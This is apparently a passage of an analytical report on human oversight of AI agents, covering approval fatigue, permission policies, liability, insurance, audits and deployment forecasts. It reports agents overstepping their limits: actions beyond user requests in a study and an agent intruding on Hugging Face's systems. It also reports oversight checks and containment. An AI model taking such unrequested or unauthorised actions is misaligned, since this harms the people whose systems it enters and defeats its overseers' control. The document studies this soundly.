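The best evidence of approval fatigue comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. In August 2026 it made auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with an automatic check, the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

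Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and swapped one prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own code and had little to lose, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking fastest from the start. Even so, a 5% catch rate is far too low for a hospital to rely on.

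Letting people write rules in advance doesn't necessarily protect them better against agent overreach. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some reviewed every action individually. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. The rule-writers' block rate for excessive actions was 20 percentage points lower. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and manually approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through.

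Attitudes are also a poor guide to delegation. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), a study of 392 trials, people who reported high trust in the AI still checked its work or refused its help 79% of the time. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), and found that scrutiny depended on time pressure as well as trust and risk. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference.

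Three measurements could help to separate earned trust from habit.

| Measurement | If people have learned when to trust the agent | If they approve out of habit |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught as approvals add up | Stays steady | Falls |
| Time spent on each approval | Longer for risky or irreversible actions | Short for everything |
| Checking after a new model arrives | Rises for a while | Stays the same |

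Anthropic's experiment suggests that, on the first measurement, users approve requests out of habit. But Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of permission prompts, so they do still read some requests. A hospital could test its own clerks by planting one false invoice in every 200 and counting how many they catch.

Competition produces a different pattern, in which a company reviews less of the agent's work after raising its output targets, even though the agent's error rate hasn't changed. Human review shrank this way at the software company that wanted to double its engineers' output, but nobody there had a good measure of hidden defects. The Claude Code figures have also been harder to interpret since August, because a new user can now give the agent more autonomy just by keeping the default settings.

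### Who pays when an agent errs

An AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it. A company therefore generally can't avoid liability by blaming its software, as it might by showing that an employee was acting for his own purposes.

Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline later suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in 2024 and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. California has also limited a related defense by law. From January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a claim by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

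Software can also make contracts that bind its owner. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, led its software to trade with another firm's program at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and the other firm sued. Singapore's highest court ruled in 2020 that Quoine had broken its contract. The judges considered what the other firm's programmer had known to decide whether that firm had knowingly exploited a mistake. That test will be harder to apply to a language model, because no programmer chose the prices it offers.

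The company that deploys an agent may then try to recover the money from the agent's supplier, but software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability, often at a year's fees. Suppose the hospital pays $60,000 a year for its payment agent, and the agent sends $300,000 to a thief. Under such a cap, the hospital would bear at least $240,000 of the loss even if the supplier was clearly at fault.

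Product liability law can hold the supplier directly liable. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but need not prove negligence. The directive protects individuals, not companies, and doesn't cover purely financial losses. A patient injured by a defective dosing agent could claim under it, but a hospital whose agent overpaid for gloves could not.

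American law is less settled. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a claim over a teenager's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, partly on the basis that its app was a product. The parties later agreed to settle, so there was no verdict on whether the app was defective. Two Senate bills from 2025 also address developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers under federal product liability law, while the RISE Act would shield developers from some claims when professionals use their systems, provided the developers disclose enough about those systems.

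### What an insurer needs to know

To price a policy, an insurer estimates how often a client will claim (frequency, f), how much a claim will cost (severity, S), and how likely clients are to claim together. It must also hold capital for bad years, on which investors expect a return. Leaving out office costs and profit, the yearly premium for each of N clients is about

f × S + rK/N

where K is the capital the insurer holds beyond its expected claims and r is the return on it.

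Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. Expected claims come to $10,000 per hospital. If the failures are independent, more than 20 hospitals will claim in the same year less than once in 500 years, so the insurer might hold an extra $10 million in capital. A 10% return on that capital adds $1,000 to each premium, making it $11,000. If all the hospitals use the same model and fail together, the insurer needs an extra $990 million, and the premium rises to $109,000 even though the agents are just as reliable. A hospital that uses an unusual model could therefore deserve a discount even if its agent makes slightly more mistakes.

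Insurers have little data on how often AI agents will lead to claims or how large those claims will be. If 300 hospitals had no claims in a year, insurers could conclude only that the yearly claim rate is probably below 1%, by the rule of three, and a model update could make even that figure unreliable. The size of claims is even harder to estimate because the worst losses may not have happened yet.

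### Exclusions, and the cover on sale

Most insurance that covers AI losses wasn't written to do so. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes it, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times.

Insurers are starting to exclude AI-related claims. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI from a company's general liability policy, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. The insurer Berkley goes further, excluding any claim arising from any use of AI by anyone. Wording that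 broad might backfire, because it could cover predictive text, and courts interpret ambiguous exclusions against the insurer.

These exclusions affect the sectors differently. A waterworks whose agent poisons customers would normally claim on its general liability policy, the kind the standard exclusions target. A hospital's dosing errors mostly fall under malpractice cover, where it may matter whether a person was involved. If a doctor misses an error in an AI's notes, malpractice insurance should pay. It is less clear whether it would pay if the notes trigger a prescription with no human decision, so a hospital that removes human review might also lose its cover.

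The victim of a runaway agent may be better insured than its operator. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, considers the attack on Hugging Face. A typical cyber policy covers the victim for unauthorised access, whether the intruder is a person or a program. The operator's policy may require a "system failure" or a wrongful act, which is hard to show when an agent has acted independently on someone else's computers.

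Companies can buy AI-specific cover, but only in limited amounts. Munich Re insures against errors by AI models up to $50 million, Hindustan Times reports, and the head of a specialist insurer said that the billions in cover the largest developers want isn't available. Insurers often audit the AI by testing it in simulations before offering a policy. Harbor, a start-up that has raised $10 million, plans to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026).

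Some in the industry oppose AI exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that exclusions would increase disputes and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere for cover. Marsh has an interest here because it makes its money by placing cover. Erin Kenneally argues in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers are excluding AI faster than they are covering it. She also has an interest, because her company sells evidence for pricing AI risks.

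### Insurance for a single task

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Agentic Risk Standard that covers each job separately. If the customer risks only the fee, as with a report or a set of slides, a third party holds the fee until someone verifies the work. If the agent must handle the customer's money first, an underwriter prices the risk and may require the agent's provider to post collateral. The underwriter reimburses the customer for failures listed in the agreement.

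For a $25,000 invoice, the provider might post $5,000 as collateral. If the agent sends the money to a thief, the underwriter repays the hospital, keeps the collateral and loses $20,000. If that happens once in 1,000 invoices, the premium must be at least $20, four times the $5 it costs to have a clerk review the invoice. Insurance is cheaper than review only if the failure rate is below one in 4,000.

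The standard doesn't say how to estimate that rate, and its simulation uses assumed risk figures. Some of its authors work for companies in this market. The scheme also needs a reliable judge of whether the agent failed, so it suits payments much better than medical treatment, where the cause of an injury may be unclear and money can't undo it.

### Audits and pledges

Audits could supply some of the evidence that insurers lack. Illinois will require annual audits of large AI developers from 2028. California's approach is a registry of AI auditors, which helps people find out who the auditors are but doesn't make audits more thorough.

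Other commitments are voluntary. In September 2026 six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord can't be enforced in court, but David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurers could help enforce it. If staff had reported a safety problem internally under the accord, an insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover the directors' personal liability. That risk could make directors act on reports, but it could also discourage staff from writing them.

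Anthropic also pledged in September to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators can see failures that a company might leave out of a yearly report. But all these measures concern developers, and an insurer covering a hospital also needs to know what the hospital lets its agent do.

### Whether insurers and courts set the pace

Brokers and insurers told the Wall Street Journal that insurance could help police AI, because insurers can demand safeguards as a condition of cover. This already happens where operators need insurance to get permission, as with California's driverless taxis and Utah's prescribing pilots. It could also work for frequent, moderate losses such as wrong payments, because insurers would soon learn from claims which controls work.

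So far, though, most companies haven't waited. Large firms expanded their use of agents in the same year the exclusions appeared, and many may not know whether their policies still cover that use. Courts are slower; the Quoine case took almost three years from the trades to the final judgment, long enough for a supplier to replace its model several times. Insurers and courts will probably respond to rare disasters only after losses occur, because until the first one happens, insurers have no claims on which to base prices and courts have no case to decide.

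Liability also deters a company only up to what it can pay. A firm with $5 million that risks causing $100 million in damage can ignore 95% of the possible harm, since the victims would bear it if the firm went bankrupt. Compulsory insurance would make the firm pay for the whole risk in advance. But if no insurer will sell $100 million of cover, requiring it amounts to a ban, so a legislator who sets the required amount is also deciding when the agent may be used.

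## Forecasts of the order and the dates

A hospital planning its staffing for 2030 needs some idea of what regulators will let agents do by then. Nobody appears to have published a forecast of the order in which the three trust gaps will close, or of the order in which medicine, finance and infrastructure will let agents act alone. Forecasters have predicted dates for a few specific uses and for many abilities, but those abilities could arrive long before anyone lets agents use them.

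### Dates for driverless cars and prescriptions

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three surveys of its 339 experts, along with answers from the public and from superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In one question, respondents forecast the share of US ride-hailing trips that would be in cars that drive themselves without human help, at least under limited conditions. The researchers put the share at 0.27% in late 2024.

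Medicine has a similar question on a public forecasting site, Metaculus' *When will AI independently prescribe the majority of medication in the U.S.?*

| Question | Who answered | Median | Middle 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips in 2027 | Experts, summer 2025 | 7% | 3% to 15% |
| | Superforecasters, summer 2025 | 2% | 1% to 5% |
| Driverless share in 2030 | Experts, summer 2025 | 20% | 10% to 40% |
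| | Superforecasters, summer 2025 | 8% | 3% to 25% |
| Date when AI independently prescribes most US medication | 26 Metaculus users, June 2026 | November 2046 | May 2038 to March 2068 |

The ranges for cars show how much people disagreed with one another. Individual experts were also unsure. The typical expert gave a 25% chance that the 2030 share would be below 8% and a 25% chance that it would be above 35%. The optimists mostly extrapolated Waymo's growth. One assumed that its fleet would keep growing 2.3-fold a year, from 1,500 cars to 104,000 by the end of 2030. The pessimists expected each new city to need its own engineering, and pointed to snow, unions and differing state rules.

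The experts' forecast of 7% for 2027 looks too high. McKinsey's *Where to next?* counts more than 450,000 driverless rides a week in the United States. If there are about 14 million ride-hailing trips a day, as one panellist's calculation implies, the driverless share is roughly 0.5%. Reaching 7% would take about 15 times as many driverless rides, while reaching the superforecasters' 2% would take a little over four times as many. The superforecasters' figure seems more plausible, even if driverless rides have grown since McKinsey's count.

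The prescribing forecast is weaker evidence because so few people made it. In July 2025, the Metaculus median was April 2050. It moved more than three years earlier in under a year, but a few forecasters changing their minds could have caused that. The forecast is also about prescribing most of the country's medication, so Utah could let an AI renew low-risk prescriptions on its own two decades earlier without contradicting it.

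The same wording problem makes it risky to infer an order from separate questions. Metaculus also lists May 2032 for autonomous surgery on a human, 14 years before its date for AI prescribing most drugs. The surgery question appears to concern a first operation, while the prescription question concerns a majority of all prescriptions, so the dates don't show that Metaculus users expect surgeons to lose control before prescribers do.

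Neither organisation appears to have a comparable question about agents that move money or switch power lines. Murphy and colleagues also asked the panel to predict what share of panellists will say, at the end of 2030, that each of nine barriers significantly slowed AI adoption. The barriers include unreliability, restrictive regulation and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing systems. This is the nearest thing to a forecast about gates. The answers will show what experts blame for delays, but the question covers entertainment as well as hospitals.

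### Dates for what AI will be able to do

Forecasts of capability are more common. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The definition is demanding, since a commercial system must outperform 90% of professionals on nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

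The panel also forecast when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Experts gave 2030, superforecasters 2028 and the public 2037. A model at that level would fail one such task in five, so these forecasts are very little help in predicting when a hospital could let an agent choose insulin doses.

Expert forecasts of this kind have tended to underestimate the pace of progress. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours. METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. In 2025, the panel's median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the even harder fourth tier saturated in September 2026. The Forecasting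 Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that recent results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Some medical forecasts are also about what AI will be able to do, though people may read them as forecasts of what it will be allowed to do. Topol (2026) quotes Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, as expecting that, within a couple of years, models will diagnose better than the vast majority of expert clinicians. An August 2026 essay in *JAMA* went further, according to Medical Economics, arguing that AI working alone could soon give better care than doctors who use AI, and that supervision might make the care worse. Part of its argument, as epocrates describes it, is that doctors are unreliable judges of when to trust a model, and that experts are especially prone to reject good advice.

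If that is right, requiring a doctor's approval could end up harming patients. But much of the evidence for AI's superiority comes from simulated consultations and written cases that supply the necessary facts, while Utah's prescribing AI has to rely on what patients remember to mention.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of driverless cars have mostly been far too early. In 2017 General Motors planned to launch driverless taxis in big cities in 2019, but its subsidiary Cruise didn't charge passengers for driverless rides until 2022. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis within about a year. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car.

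Consultants did little better. METRO Magazine's *By 2030, 25% of miles driven in U.S. could be in shared* (2017) reported a forecast that shared self-driving electric cars could account for a quarter of American driving by 2030. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, and by June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven a total of less than 0.01% of that distance without a human driver. More recent forecasts are cautious. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) expects large numbers of robotaxis in 40 to 80 cities by 2035, and the specialists McKinsey surveyed have pushed their forecast dates one to two years later since 2023.

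The best-known medical forecast came from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong about the timing. Radiologists also choose scans, perform procedures and advise other doctors. Even when AI reads images well, someone needs to take responsibility for the reading. In the Swedish breast screening trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram.

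In March 2023, 18 forecasters on Metaculus gave a median date of June 2025 for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to reach 1,000 authorised AI-enabled medical devices (*When will the US FDA authorize 1,000 AI/ML-enabled medical devices?*, 2023). The site now gives the date as December 2024, about six months earlier than forecast. Nearly all of those devices do one narrow job. For devices built on language models, forecasters on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the FDA have authorized a medical device that incorporates LLM-based functionality* gave a 1% chance of authorisation by the end of March 2026, and the FDA had authorised none by then.

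People who forecast AI's abilities well can still misjudge its effects on society. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay in 2021 predicting what 2026 would look like. In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor call the essay's technical predictions "eerily accurate" but judge its predictions about social impact much less successful.

This record probably exaggerates how bad deployment forecasts are, because famous failures are easier to remember than dull successes. It still gives some reason to expect autonomous work in public or with patients to arrive later than confidently predicted, and to expect AI systems to pass tests earlier than predicted.

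### Four views of the next two years

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who also worked on the agent reliability tests, expect slow deployment in high-stakes work however fast the models improve. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes between inventing better AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. They looked at about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour, such as whether someone might commit a crime, to make decisions about them. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. They think safety is a major reason for this, because complex models fail in ways that testers don't foresee.

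Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, possibly to treat the sepsis. They add that learning from real use is slow where errors can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing millions of games, but driverless cars took more than two decades because nobody could safely let them make that many mistakes.

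This argument is strongest for medicine and power grids. It is weaker for payments, because a hospital can test an agent on old invoices. A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields but objects to using that slowness to play down AI's overall impact.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, attributes the delays to a "march of nines". He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the last. Rabanser and colleagues share this view. Karpathy had a perfect ride in a Waymo car around 2014, but such a ride shows only that the first nine is in place. Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there. At that pace, a payment agent that gets 99% of invoices right would need another five to seven and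 a half years to reach 99.999%, compared with about three if METR's trend applied to invoices.

Patel objected that self-driving teams had to solve basic perception and common sense first, whereas language models already have much of both. Karpathy doubted how much of either the models get without further work, but he agreed that software is far easier to change than anything physical. In October he spoke of a "decade of agents", according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. By February 2026 he was saying that coding agents had barely worked before December and had since become reliable, as The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is unrecognizable now that AI agents actually work* reports. This quick reversal on coding is consistent with the march of nines, because a programmer can use an agent that is right most of the time and run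 the code to check whether it works.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, expects AI development to speed up. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, agents automate coding and then AI research, and each generation of models helps build the next. People give the agents more authority before they can verify how the agents behave, because they fear a rival company or country will do so first. Governments then create special economic zones where robots can build factories with little regulation. The group's members have since moved their dates to about 2029 as of October 2025, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*.

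The heads of the leading AI companies also expect rapid progress, and some now want to slow it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself, though his company still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. All three run companies that sell AI, so their forecasts of its power also serve as advertising. But cancelling a release, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-6.1 Astra, costs a company money.

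None of these people has published dates for agents acting alone in medicine, finance and infrastructure, so the table is an inference from their arguments.

| View | What it implies for 2027 and 2028 that the others don't |
|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Hospitals and utilities keep people in charge even of some tasks that agents do well |
| Karpathy | Agents stay near 99% for longer than their demonstrations suggest, even where no rule holds them back |
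| AI Futures Project | AI companies hand most of their research to agents, and governments start to waive rules to keep up with rivals |
| Leaders who want pacing | Developers hold back finished models because they can't contain them, so releases slip while abilities grow |

### Three possible orders

One possible order is that agents become reliable first, people then learn to verify their work, and containment comes last. No one seems to argue for the whole sequence, so this is a reconstruction from the steady rise in test scores and from researchers who expect containment to get harder as models improve. This order would be wrong if regulators or firms let error-prone agents act alone mainly because someone had limited the damage they could do. California already did something like this when it allowed Waymo's early service in a small area before anyone could prove it was safe.

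A second order is by task, with agents taking over low-stakes, reversible and checkable decisions first in every field. Karpathy argues for part of this order. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* summarises his view that AI improves fastest where a computer can reliably check the result, because developers can then reward correct answers in training. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise treat highly consequential tasks separately from the rest. Extending these arguments to an order across medicine, finance and infrastructure is again a reconstruction. A single reckless company wouldn't be enough to count against this order, but a pattern of agents choosing insulin doses at several hospitals while staff at several banks still approved every change to a small credit limit would be.

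The third order depends on institutions, with agents acting alone first wherever a regulator gives them a way to do so. Utah is the obvious example. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (*JAMA*, 2026) treats Utah's agreement with Doctronic as the start of AI prescribing without a doctor and examines the FDA's role. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the state's approach a flawed regulatory playbook. Neither claims that regulators set the order across all fields, so this order is also a reconstruction.

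Federal policy gives the institutional order some support. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that helps clinicians make decisions. According to STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026), many generative tools that would probably have needed the agency's approval before could now reach clinics without it, although the tools had not become any safer. The institutional order would be wrong if agents spread at about the same time in places with very different rules, or if several states copied Utah and few companies could get insurance to use the new route. Trading programs are earlier evidence against it, because they spread before regulators had set specific limits for them.

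Utah's pilots fit both the second and third orders, since the state chose acne creams and refills partly because errors there do little harm. Blood thinners would better test which order is right, because a wrong refill can kill. If Utah lets an AI renew blood thinner prescriptions alone by the end of 2028 while other states still require a doctor for allergy tablets, institutions will have mattered more than the task.

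### How faster research could change the order

AI could shorten the wait for trust by helping people to write proofs, build simulators and find weaknesses in agents. It can't make a patient's kidneys react sooner. Suppose a project needs R months of research and testing that AI can speed up s times, and W months of waiting that it can't. The total is

T = R/s + W

A payment agent might need ten months of research and two months of live use. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the total falls from 12 months to three. The ADVOCATE programme for heart failure has a 39-month plan. If 12 of those months were research and 27 were trials and review, the same tenfold speed-up would cut the total only to about 28 months, and even faster research could not bring it below 27.

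Regulators may not accept simulated evidence as a substitute for waiting for real-world evidence. Forecasters in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the FDA accept an Investigational New Drug (IND) application* gave a 9% chance that by the end of 2035 the FDA would accept a request to start human trials of a new drug supported only by computer simulations. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, allow a rapid expansion of experiments on people to speed up AI development.

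The timing of legal and regulatory changes is harder to predict. The FDA loosened its guidance without waiting for a new trial, but the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI until at least December 2027. AI can draft a rule in minutes, but legislators still have to agree on who is liable when an agent kills someone. Utilities also have to buy and install the meters they would need to check an agent's switching decisions.

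Research has limits too. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful, and a model that writes tests may overlook the same problems as the agent being tested. Faster research also leads developers to replace models sooner. If they released a new one every three months, a 27-month trial would end with evidence about a model nine generations old.

Faster proofs and tests would most likely widen the spread between tasks. Agents that handle payments, software and grid planning would gain the most, while agents that treat patients would gain less unless regulators decided to accept less evidence.
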